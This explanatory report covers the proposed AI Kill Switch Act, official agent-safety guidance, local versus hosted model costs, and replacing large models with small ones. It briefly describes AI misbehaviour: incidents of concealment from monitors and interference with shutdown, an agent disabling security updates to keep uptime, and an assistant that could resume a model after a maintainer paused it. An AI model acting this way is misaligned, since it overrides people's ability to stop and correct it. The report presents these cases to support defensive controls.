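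The United States does not currently require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 23 July 2026, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to add this requirement. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would have the Department of Homeland Security write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment.

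The draft text that Lieu published covers a company only if it meets two tests. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The draft can cover companies that operate a product containing such a model, as well as those that trained the model.

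| Company | Over $100 million of computing in the model? | At least $500 million in revenue from it? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier that trains and hosts a leading model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large software company whose hosted product contains that model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small company whose issue tracker uses that model | Yes | No | No |
| A company that trains and hosts a small labelling model | No | Unlikely | No |

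Ordinary software projects fall far below the revenue threshold, although the department would have to update the definitions every year. It is less clear whether the definitions cover developers that only publish weights for download, because the draft refers to a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a download may not count as one.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. It would also have 15 days to report a covered incident. These incidents include loss of control, concealment from a monitoring system, interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

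After such an incident, the department could order action proportionate to its nature and urgency. The sponsors describe a graduated response, in which the government might first slow a model down or disable one capability. The draft, however, requires the department only to consider such a framework when writing the rules, not to adopt one. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

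The bill also has a gap, because it does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. The idea has support in both parties, and MeriTalk reported in October that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also wants developers to maintain a kill switch. But from January, Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), while a Republican remains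 president. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Small projects may face a kill switch requirement in a customer's contract before they face one from Congress. MeriTalk reports that Oregon's governor ordered the state in September to develop safeguards for buying AI and, as part of that work, to consider a kill switch for certain systems. If Oregon adopts that safeguard, a small vendor might have to demonstrate a kill switch to sell such a system to the state.

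### When an order switches off somebody else's model

A team below the bill's thresholds could still lose its AI feature if the issue-tracker assistant uses a hosted model and the department orders the supplier to shut that model down. The supplier would have to notify affected users as far as practicable, but the draft does not guarantee them advance warning. The supplier would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the model would stay off during that time. The department would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal.

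Even a mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department had to answer, and a court challenge would probably take longer. A company can leave bug reports for that long, but if it uses the same model to answer urgent customer messages, it would need another way to answer them.

The government can cause such an interruption without the bill. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

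In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that shutting down AI systems could disrupt workflows overnight and cause economic harm if the government acts too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that small companies are more exposed, since they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money for alternatives. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point objects that AI now runs on phones, laptops and many networks, so anyone who wanted to switch it all off would first have to find it.

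Supporters reply that people are more willing to use a powerful technology when they can reliably stop it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. Barlet partly agrees, because he thinks uncertainty often discourages companies more than regulation does. Guccione also sees value in controls that customers can check without relying on a supplier's assurances.

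The draft addresses some of the critics' concerns by having the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Switching to an earlier version would spare many customers a complete outage if that version does not have the same fault. Wilson's objection is sound against a plan to stop all AI, but H.R. 9917 targets a few large commercial services whose operators know where their servers are.

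Neither side offers much evidence about the size of the effect. The critics work for security companies, which may sell products to worried customers, and Beall's organisation campaigns for the bill. I give more weight to the narrower claim that a business should prepare for losing its model, which holds whether or not Congress acts. Guccione recommends listing where a business uses AI models, which suppliers they depend on and what data they connect to, then setting up a fallback for the most important processes. Barlet recommends avoiding unnecessary dependence on one supplier.

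### Advice on agents

The official advice covers many more projects than the laws do. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organisations to start with a small set of permitted actions and extend it as they learn how the agent behaves.

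This supports initially withholding the agent's permission to close reports in the issue tracker. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval, because an agent could wrongly classify a risky action as routine.

They also recommend a way to interrupt an agent during a task, automatic restrictions on its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return it to a version known to work. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. One of their examples is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. A limit on spending or on the number of actions might not catch this, since the agent could do the damage by changing one setting.

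Australia's government gives its own agencies more explicit advice on shutdown. It recommends kill switches, rollback to the last known safe state, and secure decommissioning so that a retired agent does not keep its access. The tools, logs and data it leaves behind also need securing.

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a broader condition for shutdown. It says organisations should be able to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so. An assistant that mislabels half of all bug reports would meet this condition even if the errors did no harm.

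These documents all state that people should be able to stop an AI system and limit or repair the damage. The authorities that issued them often draw on the same engineering traditions and read one another's work, and their consensus does not show that the recommended measures reduce harm. The six agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That is partly why their advice to prefer reversible actions is sensible, since a team that cannot predict an agent's mistakes should at least be able to undo them.

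### Less data, a smaller model or no AI

Few of the rules on shutdown help a team decide how large a model it needs or where to run it. Data protection law is more relevant to where the model runs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already binds most organisations that handle personal data in Europe. Its data minimisation principle limits the personal data they process to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.

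This principle doesn't require local processing. A team could remove customers' names from bug reports before sending the reports to a hosted model, which would probably label them just as well. A team that gives a local model every customer's complete log may violate the principle even if no data leaves its server. Local deployment helps most when the personal details are necessary for the task or hard to remove. The team still has to decide how long to keep the model's inputs and outputs.

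The French standards body AFNOR goes further than most authorities on the choice of model. In 2024 it published a voluntary specification on frugal AI, which covers the environmental impact of AI services. To call a service frugal, an organisation must first show that it needs AI rather than a less resource-intensive solution to the same problem. The producer, supplier and customer must also adopt good practices to reduce the service's impact, and must question whether the service is needed, given the planet's ecological limits.

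The UK government's *AI Playbook*, a guide for public servants, similarly advises them to choose the right tool for the job and accept that an established technology may solve a problem more easily than AI. Neither document sets a maximum number of parameters. Their reasoning favours a small model over a large one when both do the task well enough, but a team has to test whether they do.

For the issue tracker, the maintainers would first try a form with checkboxes or a few keyword rules, then a small model, and then a large one only for the reports that the others handle badly. The order matters because a team that starts with the large model will probably find that it works, and may then have little reason to check whether the form would have been enough.

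## How local deployment works and what it costs

A team that still needs a model after trying forms and keyword rules has to decide where to run it. To run it locally, the team downloads the model's weights and takes over work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as buying hardware and fixing security holes. Running the model locally will probably cost a small team more than a hosted service, because the team can't keep the hardware busy, so it needs a reason other than price to do it.

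### Where the model can run

A model can run on the user's own phone or laptop. The text of a bug report then stays on that machine, so not even the team sees it. But the team gives up control of the weights and the program, and it learns of errors only if the program reports them.

A company server handles requests from many people on one machine, and source code and logs can stay on the company's network. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) describe such a server at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron and argue that it makes it much easier to comply with data protection rules. A privacy problem remains inside the company, because prompts from several departments share the same memory and logs.

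This sharing can leak text. A server may store its calculations for the beginning of one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. Somebody who guesses how a colleague's prompt begins can tell from the delay whether the guess is right. vLLM's *Security*, a documentation page for a popular program that runs models on servers, recommends attaching a secret value to each request so that only requests with the same value share stored calculations.

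An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so text can leave it only if somebody physically carries it out. Somebody also has to carry in every new model and security fix, so fixes tend to arrive late. Maintainers also can't use the off switch from home.

A private server rented from a cloud company is the weakest form of local deployment. The team chooses the model and decides when to change it, but the cloud company owns the machine that holds the prompts and weights, and can raise the price or end the contract.

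A team that uses Ollama and promises its users privacy should also turn off Ollama's cloud models and web search. Ollama's documentation describes a setting for this.

### From download to running service

If the team chooses a company server for its issue-tracker assistant, it first needs an open-weight model that is good enough and fits the machine. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, considered only models that scored within 20% of the best commercial ones on benchmarks, ran on typical company hardware, had a licence that allows commercial use and had an active developer community. These criteria make sense for a general assistant, but for labelling bug reports, a test on a few hundred of the project's own reports is more useful than a mathematics benchmark.

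Open-weight models come with different conditions, so the licence needs careful reading. GLM-5.2, the model that Pegatron ran, has the MIT licence, which is short and permits nearly any use. The download folder for Meta's Llama 3.1 contains both a licence and a separate use policy, according to the file list in Debian's copy of the llama.cpp instructions. A team that ships a model inside its desktop program is also redistributing the model, and a licence may set conditions for that.

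*Host a local model (maximum privacy)*, part of the documentation for a small programming tool called gmuse, advises treating model downloads like programs and preferring official sources. The team can verify a download by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash the publisher lists. A match shows that the file arrived unaltered, but the model could still be poor or the publisher dishonest.

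Pinning the model file means recording its hash and always loading that exact file, preferably from the team's own storage. Otherwise, the same model name may point to a different file next year, and the assistant may start labelling reports differently even though the team changed nothing.

Publishers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so the next step is to quantize them. With llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers, the team converts the download to the program's file format and then runs a second command that reduces the weights to about four bits each. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp*, the program expands the weights again when it calculates. It can also keep some weights at higher precision, which greatly reduces the error from quantizing while taking up only a little more space.

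Quantizing a model takes much more memory than running the result, because the machine has to hold the original and the smaller copy at once. A llama.cpp guide hosted by Mintlify recommends at least 350 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. Many teams therefore download a file that someone else has quantized, so they have to trust that person as well as the original publisher. Pegatron first served GLM-5.2 from a community version and later switched to NVIDIA's official one.

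The team then loads the file into an inference program. Ollama is the easiest choice for one person or a small group. By default, it handles one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 others. It also limits the context to 4,096 tokens by default, so a bug report with a long log will not fit unless the team raises the limit. vLLM suits a server with many users because it processes simultaneous requests together.

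Both programs need protection because strangers do find and use open servers. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The hosting company centron warns against changing this default without adding access control, because Ollama's interface has no authentication. vLLM can require a key, but the key protects only some of the addresses at which the server accepts commands. At the others, anyone can query the model, pause it, cancel requests in progress or replace its weights. The vLLM documentation advises operators to put the server behind a reverse proxy, a program that forwards only permitted requests.

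The team should also log which model file produced each label, so that it can find the reports a faulty version mislabelled. Logging the full prompts is riskier because it copies customers' names into another file. For this reason, gmuse advises against detailed debugging logs in sensitive settings.

When a better model appears, the team can run the old and new versions on the same old reports and compare the labels before switching. It should keep the previous file, which takes up about 5 GB, so that it can go back within minutes. It should also store the weights separately from the inference program, so that it can restore older weights without bringing back any security holes in an older version of the program.

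### How much memory and speed the model needs

A model's weights have to fit in memory, preferably that of a graphics processor, which is much faster than a computer's main memory. The arithmetic is simple:

memory for weights in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Eight billion parameters at 4 bits therefore take 4 GB. Real files are somewhat larger. A common four-bit format in llama.cpp uses about 4.89 bits per weight on average, according to the guide on Mintlify, so an eight-billion-parameter Llama model takes 4.9 GB. Peng and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would need about 1.5 TB at 16 bits. Their four-bit version takes 465 GB, which is more than 4 bits per weight would require, because each block of 16 weights needs an extra scaling number and some parts stay at higher precision.

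The model also needs working memory. For each token it reads or writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. It does this in each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and each layer has several parallel units called heads. The space needed is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

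A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, of key-value cache per token. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 1 GiB.

For one user, the weights and working memory together take up about 6 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. But every simultaneous request needs its own working memory, so twenty requests of 8,192 tokens each need 20 GiB in total, about four times as much as the weights. Quantization can also shrink the working memory. According to Ollama's documentation, storing it at 8 bits halves its size, usually with no noticeable effect on quality, while 4 bits quarters it with a loss of quality that may be noticeable in long texts.

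The speed limit for a single user comes from moving the weights. To write one token, the processor has to read all the weights from memory once, so:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

If a processor has to read 4 GB of weights for each token, and its memory delivers 400 GB a second, it can generate at most 100 tokens a second. With a more realistic 4.9 GB of weights, the limit is about 82, and it falls to about 67 if the processor also has to read 1 GiB of working memory for each token. Actual speeds are lower than these limits.

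This limit does not apply to the prompt, because the model can process many prompt tokens in one pass. It is also less severe for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, so it needs enough memory to hold all of them but generates text much faster than a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

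If 20 people are waiting, the processor can read the weights once and write a token for each, so the total output can be many times the single-user limit. A busy server therefore costs far less per token than a quiet one, and most of the disagreement about the cost of local deployment comes from this difference.

### When the hardware pays for itself

A simple formula gives the time it takes for bought hardware to pay for itself:

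months = purchase price ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly local running cost)

If the running cost is as high as the hosted bill, the hardware never pays for itself. The table is based on a machine that costs $12,000 to buy and $300 a month to run. The last column also includes ten hours of staff time a month at $60 an hour.

| Tokens a month | Hosted price per million tokens | Hosted bill a month | Payback | Payback with staff time |
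|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $4 | $80 | Never | Never |
| 160 million | $4 | $640 | 35 months | Never |
| 500 million | $4 | $2,000 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 500 million | $0.20 | $100 | Never | Never |

The issue-tracker assistant's usage falls far below the first row of the table. If it handles 50 reports a day and uses 3,000 tokens on each, it needs 4.5 million tokens a month, which would cost $18 at the assumed hosted price of $4 per million tokens. No plausible local machine would cost less, though a team might still accept the extra cost for privacy or to avoid depending on a supplier.

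The price in the last row makes an even larger difference. The assumed $4 is a blended price for a fairly capable hosted model. A $12,000 machine would more likely run a much smaller model, which companies rent out cheaply. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) lists a hosted eight-billion-parameter Llama model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At $0.20, the team would have to process 1.5 billion tokens a month just to cover the $300 running cost.

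So if the team replaces a large hosted model with a small local one, most of the saving probably comes from using a smaller model. The team could have had that saving with a small hosted model, without buying hardware.

Idle capacity adds a further cost. A workload of 500 million tokens a month averages about 193 tokens a second. If all the requests arrive in 160 working hours, the machine has to handle about 870 tokens a second during those hours and is idle for the rest of the month. A team has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hours, whereas a supplier can use the same processor for other customers when the team doesn't need it.

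A team that rents a server has no upfront purchase to recover. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies that adopt language models, treats graphics processors rented by the hour as a recurring cost, like a hosted service's bill. On this basis, renting is either cheaper than the hosted service from the first month or never cheaper, and the team can stop if renting turns out to cost more.

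### Why the published studies disagree

Two studies of the same graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, suggest very different payback times. Pan and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 3 months for models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small firms, gives about 24 years for a firm that processes one million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, the card would pay for itself in less than a year.

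Pan and colleagues compare nine open-weight models with leading commercial services. They calculate payback time much as above, dividing the price of the graphics cards by the monthly saving. For the largest models, whose cards cost up to $240,000, payback takes between 4 months and nearly 6 years, depending on the model and the hosted service it replaces. But they assume that the cards run at full capacity throughout working hours. They count only the graphics cards and their electricity, not the rest of the computer, and leave staffing and maintenance to future work.

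The assumption that the hardware runs at full capacity matters most for small firms, for which the study recommends the RTX 5090. The study describes these firms as processing fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but calculates their payback period for a card that processes 95 to 127 million. At the study's prices, a $2,000 card that processes 10 million tokens a month would take well over two years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's GPT-5, rather than the two to three months the study gives.

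The study also assumes two output tokens for every input token, and suppliers charge several times more for output. An assistant that reads a long bug report and answers with one label uses far more input than output, so its hosted bill would be much lower than the study suggests.

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) criticises Pan and colleagues for assuming that the hardware is fully used, and measures how much this assumption matters. He ran a Llama model with eight billion parameters on an H100, a data-centre processor that he priced at $6.98 an hour, and varied the number of requests per second. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

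| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

On the same machine, each token costs 24 times as much at one request per second as at 100. At the cheapest setting, responses are too slow for many interactive products, so a team can't always plan on the lowest price. These costs also cover only one of the two processors in the rented machine, so they double for a team that pays for both but uses one. On the other hand, Patil turned off the reuse of stored work between prompts, and that reuse would lower costs for many real systems.

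The issue-tracker assistant receives 50 reports a day, whereas even one request a second would amount to 86,400 a day. If the assistant ran on a rented H100 and wrote 300 tokens about each report, the machine would cost about $5,000 a month, or more than $11,000 per million output tokens. An H100 would be impractical for this workload, but a smaller machine would also be idle nearly all the time.

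A later study is even less favourable to local deployment. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, ran models of seven to eight billion parameters on an older NVIDIA processor, the A100, which costs about $2,241 a month to rent. To break even with a hosted service, it would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month if the service charged $0.60 per million tokens, or 14.9 billion if it charged $0.15. They estimate that the machine can process 288 million a month at 70% use, so a single machine could not break even at either price.

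That estimate amounts to about 157 tokens a second at full use, which is hard to reconcile with their own speed measurements. With 200 simultaneous users, the models still generated at least 20 tokens a second for each request, or about 4,000 in total. At 70% use, this would come to more than seven billion tokens a month, enough to break even at $0.60 but not at $0.15. This hardly changes the advice for most software teams, since few have 200 people sending requests day and night.

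Peng and colleagues based their cost comparison on one developer's actual use. For 28 days he used Anthropic's Claude Opus as a hosted service, and for the next 28 days he mostly used GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's hardware. The hosted service cost $8,785. At market rental prices, four processors reserved for him around the clock would have cost $10,752, while a 160-hour share of them would have cost $2,560.

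They then added $893 for power, staff and premises to each local figure. They also counted the time the developer spent repairing code, which took 275 repairs with the local models and 113 with Claude. With these costs included, shared hardware cost 40.1% less than the hosted service, and reserved hardware cost 43.8% more. The saving from shared hardware depends on how many hours the company bills, because the developer's agents ran day and night. It would disappear if the company charged him for more than about 405 of the 672 hours.

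The developer was also the study's first author, and one person's work can't show what other teams would save. Comparing list prices can also make local hardware look like a much better deal than it is. Anthropic charges much less for text that its servers have recently processed, and 99.3% of the input qualified for this discount. Without it, the hosted bill would have been $77,059.

All these comparisons set a local model against a different hosted one, apart from the cheapest prices in Olympio and colleagues' range. *Thomson* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, because it covers an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself and could also buy the same model from other companies. The reported saving from running it locally was only 19.7%, even though the organisation's system has processed 370 billion tokens since April 2026, a scale that few teams will ever reach. The saving is the organisation's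 own figure, and it is unclear how much of its engineers' time it includes.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports much larger savings, with workloads costing 2 to 26 times less on owned hardware than through a hosted service. One benchmark run cost $92.07 through a hosted service and $6.85 on a machine with eight processors. The benchmark presumably kept the machine busy throughout. If the machine were idle nine-tenths of the time, most of that thirteenfold advantage would disappear.

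A team that trains its own model also pays to build it. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, includes the cost of labelling 2,000 reports and one training run, spread over three years, which is fairer than counting only the hardware. But its hardware cost per report is based on processing 4,500 reports an hour for 4,000 hours a year, or 18 million reports a year. A hospital with 200,000 reports a year would pay 90 times as much for hardware per report if it bought the same card for this purpose alone.

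### Who patches, monitors and stops the model

Most of the hours that these studies leave out go into maintaining the server. In June 2026, the vulnerability database OSV published *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), a notice of a flaw that let people use vLLM without the required key. The flaw affected every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, which fixed it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), the security company X41 found it while auditing the source code. A team running its own server had to learn about the flaw and install the new version itself.

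Pinning can delay such repairs. Olympio and colleagues pinned vLLM at version 0.9.1 so that others could repeat their measurements, and that version has the flaw. This does little harm on a test machine, but a team that pins the version on its live server needs to review that choice regularly. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and applies them when the user restarts it. On Linux, somebody has to run the installation command again to update it.

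The team also has to watch for problems that a supplier might otherwise notice, such as a full disk, a sudden rise in requests or a model that has begun to give every report the same label. Pegatron spreads the cost of one operations engineer over about 100 developers, at roughly $30 each a month. A team of five can't do that, so one of its programmers will probably look after the server between other tasks, and the team needs a second person to cover holidays.

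Ollama's "stop" command removes a model from memory, but the next request can load it again. On macOS and Windows, Ollama also starts when the user logs in unless someone turns this off. To stop the model reliably, the team has to shut down the Ollama service and prevent it from restarting, or block requests before they reach it.

vLLM has commands to pause the model and to cancel requests in progress, which seem ideal for a kill switch. However, the command to resume needs no key either. If the assistant can send arbitrary commands over the network, it could resume the model after a maintainer has paused it, and so could anybody else who can reach the server. The reverse proxy should therefore accept these commands only from an account that the assistant can't use.

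After stopping the model, the maintainer should still turn off the assistant's feature flag and revoke its key, as with a hosted model. Otherwise, a program with a hosted fallback may start sending bug reports to another company.

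## How a small task-specific model replaces a large one

Much of the saving that people credit to local hardware comes from using a smaller model, which a team can also rent. Even a small language model may be more than the task needs, so the easiest first step is to check whether the task needs a language model at all.

### Trying the task without a language model

A fixed rule can label any report that contains a crash log as a bug. Ordinary search can find possible duplicates by ranking old reports on the words they share with the new one. If these are not enough, a team with labelled examples can train a classical text classifier. A common kind counts the words in each report and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, a scheme called TF-IDF. A simple statistical method such as logistic regression then learns how strongly each word indicates each label. Training a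 similar classifier takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, according to *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026).

Small classical classifiers can outperform much larger language models. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, predicted the severity of bug reports from the Eclipse programming tool. Two language models with seven and eight billion parameters, used without further training, did worse than all six classical classifiers in the study. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, sorted support tickets into eight categories. Logistic regression classified about 85% of the tickets correctly, compared with 48% for the best language model.

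Gupta's comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it was trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. The language models received only the category names and at most 24 examples, with no definition of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". But a team with years of labelled reports can give its own classifier the same advantage.

A new project has no such archive. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) defends using language models in this case because they can sort texts from category names or written criteria alone. Even then, the project may need the large model only temporarily, to label the first few thousand texts. A much smaller classifier can then learn from those labels. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) recommends this approach to save human effort.

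### NVIDIA's argument for small models

For tasks that do need a language model, the best-known argument for a small one is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA. The paper defines a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user's agent. In 2025, the researchers were comfortable calling most models with fewer than ten billion parameters small. This limit will rise as laptops and phones improve.

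The paper claims that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit it better than large models, and necessarily cost less for the vast majority of it. The evidence that they are powerful enough is mostly benchmark results, some of which compare a new small model with an old large one. For example, models of at most 1.7 billion parameters match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but a team choosing a model today can also choose a current large one.

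The argument that a small model fits the task is more convincing. An agent reuses a few prompts, so most of a large model's abilities go unused. The program that receives the answer usually accepts only one format, and a team can train a small model to produce it. Every call also leaves a record that the team can use as training data.

The paper estimates that running a seven-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. The authors would still use large models for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning, and they favour systems that mix both sizes.

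Among the opposing views they list is that a large model will always understand language better than a small model of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can make the small model reliable enough, and that agents already break their work into simple steps. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since a team needs a model that is good enough for the job, not necessarily the best one.

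Another opposing view is that large suppliers can keep their machines busy and spread their staff costs, which could outweigh the savings from a smaller model. The authors accept this view as valid and say "the jury is still out". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are *necessarily* cheaper, and the cost of idle hardware is a good reason to prefer the more cautious statement. They also accept that the industry may stay with large models because it started with them.

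An appendix estimates how many of the language model calls in three open-source agents a specialised small model could reliably handle:

| Agent | What it does | Estimated share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates the roles in a software company | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through screenshots and simulated input | 70% |

The paper estimates these figures by judging which of each agent's calls a small model could take over, without testing any replacements. The highest figure is for Cradle, which has to interpret images, although the paper says it does not explicitly consider models that do this. The share of calls a small model could take over may also exceed the share of cost those calls account for, because the calls that still need a large model may be the longest.

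The views are the authors' own, according to NVIDIA's page about the paper. But the company has adopted the argument in *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, which recommends NVIDIA's models and software for the job.

### What critics found

The authors invited criticism of their paper and promised to publish it. NVIDIA's correspondence page shows one letter, from July 2025, and mentions a backlog. In it, Alexei Novikov praised the paper but pointed out that some people see large reasoning models as a replacement for agents built from many small steps. The authors acknowledged this view and added that small models can also use reasoning in specialised tasks.

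Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four small jobs inside an agent: approving commands, finding relevant parts of earlier conversations, deciding what to remember and choosing a tool. They used simple methods such as search and fixed rules to set a minimum score for each job. No model reached the minimum on any job. On the approval job, one model approved almost every command and another approved almost none.

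This is strong evidence against using a small model in an agent without fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against the NVIDIA paper, which recommends fine-tuning, because Hu and Ramachandran deliberately did none. Their standard was also strict. A model had to meet it even after allowing for statistical uncertainty, and no single classical rule met both parts of it on the approval job.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample to two claims from NVIDIA. NVIDIA suggests that most agents still use large models more because of perception and company culture than because of technical limits. It also says that a small model trained on one format will not produce a malformed answer. Five off-the-shelf small models were not good enough for Wang's scheduling task. After fine-tuning, a four-billion-parameter model still gave malformed answers in 12% of cases, while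 the eight-billion version gave none.

Small models do especially badly when they have to run a whole task. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested agents on everyday jobs across simulated apps, and no model below five billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of them. They then had a large hosted model write a program that ran on the user's device. Whenever the program needed to interpret private data, such as an e-mail, it sent a small local model one limited question. This worked better than the program alone in all six of their comparisons, and the private data stayed on the device. This result supports the mixed systems that the NVIDIA researchers favour, with the large model planning and the small one answering questions.

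### Converting a task step by step

The NVIDIA paper outlines a conversion procedure but has no separate steps for testing on unseen cases, running both models together or switching over. Two conversions help fill these gaps. Wang's system decides which caregivers a home-care agency should ask to take a shift, making up to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions at a time. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's internal assistant, in which a model sends each employee's question to one of seven specialised parts.

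Wang advises teams to decide what a model should do before training a small one to do it. An early version of the scheduling agent approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and a one-line change to the prompt raised the number to 40. Fine-tuning a model again after each such change would have taken days or weeks.

Once the task is stable, the team logs each call to the large model, including the prompt, the answer and any tool commands. The NVIDIA paper recommends encrypting these logs, restricting who can read them, and collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At 50 reports a day, the issue-tracker assistant would need 200 days to reach 10,000. Simple tasks may need far fewer. Wang used 11,621 training examples, but Shukla and colleagues used about 400.

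Then the team removes private data, because a model trained on one customer's details could reveal them to another. Automated tools can mask names and account numbers, and paraphrasing can disguise the details of internal documents. Privacy rules may also limit what the team can store. NVIDIA's policies restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which made it harder to analyse errors.

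Next, the team groups the calls into recurring tasks. Software can cluster similar prompts, but for the issue-tracker assistant the groups are obvious: labelling reports, finding duplicates and drafting replies. The team can move one of these tasks to a small model and leave the others on the large one.

For each task, a software team chooses a few candidate models by licence, memory needs and the length of text they accept. A very small model is worth trying. In Shukla and colleagues' test, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters sent 94% of questions to the right place, against 96% for one with eight billion. The test set had about 274 questions, so the difference was five or six questions.

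The team can then fine-tune the small model on answers that people have checked, or distil the large model by training the small one on its answers. Distillation needs less human work but passes on the large model's mistakes. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an alarm-triage system whose developers addressed this by keeping only the large model's outputs that matched known correct answers. The issue-tracker team already has labels from its maintainers, so it has little reason to train on another model's labels.

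Testing requires cases that the model has not seen in training, but Kanatov and colleagues found that 8% of their test reports had the same text as a training report. Issue trackers contain many near-copies, so maintainers should keep known duplicates together in either the training set or the test set. Training on older reports and testing on the newest also helps, since the model will have to label future ones.

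The answers used for marking can also mislead. Shukla and colleagues report that the old 70-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned replacement both scored 96%. However, their data combined 729 original examples, apparently answers that users had liked, with 32 corrections of the old model's errors. The old model would score about 96% on such data almost by construction, because the original examples make up about 96% of it.

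Wang had a professional scheduler judge cases without knowing which model had made which decision. When the two models disagreed, the scheduler sided with the small one in 48 of 77 cases. But the small model approved 27% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20% for the large one. Comparing the models only with each other had hidden this difference.

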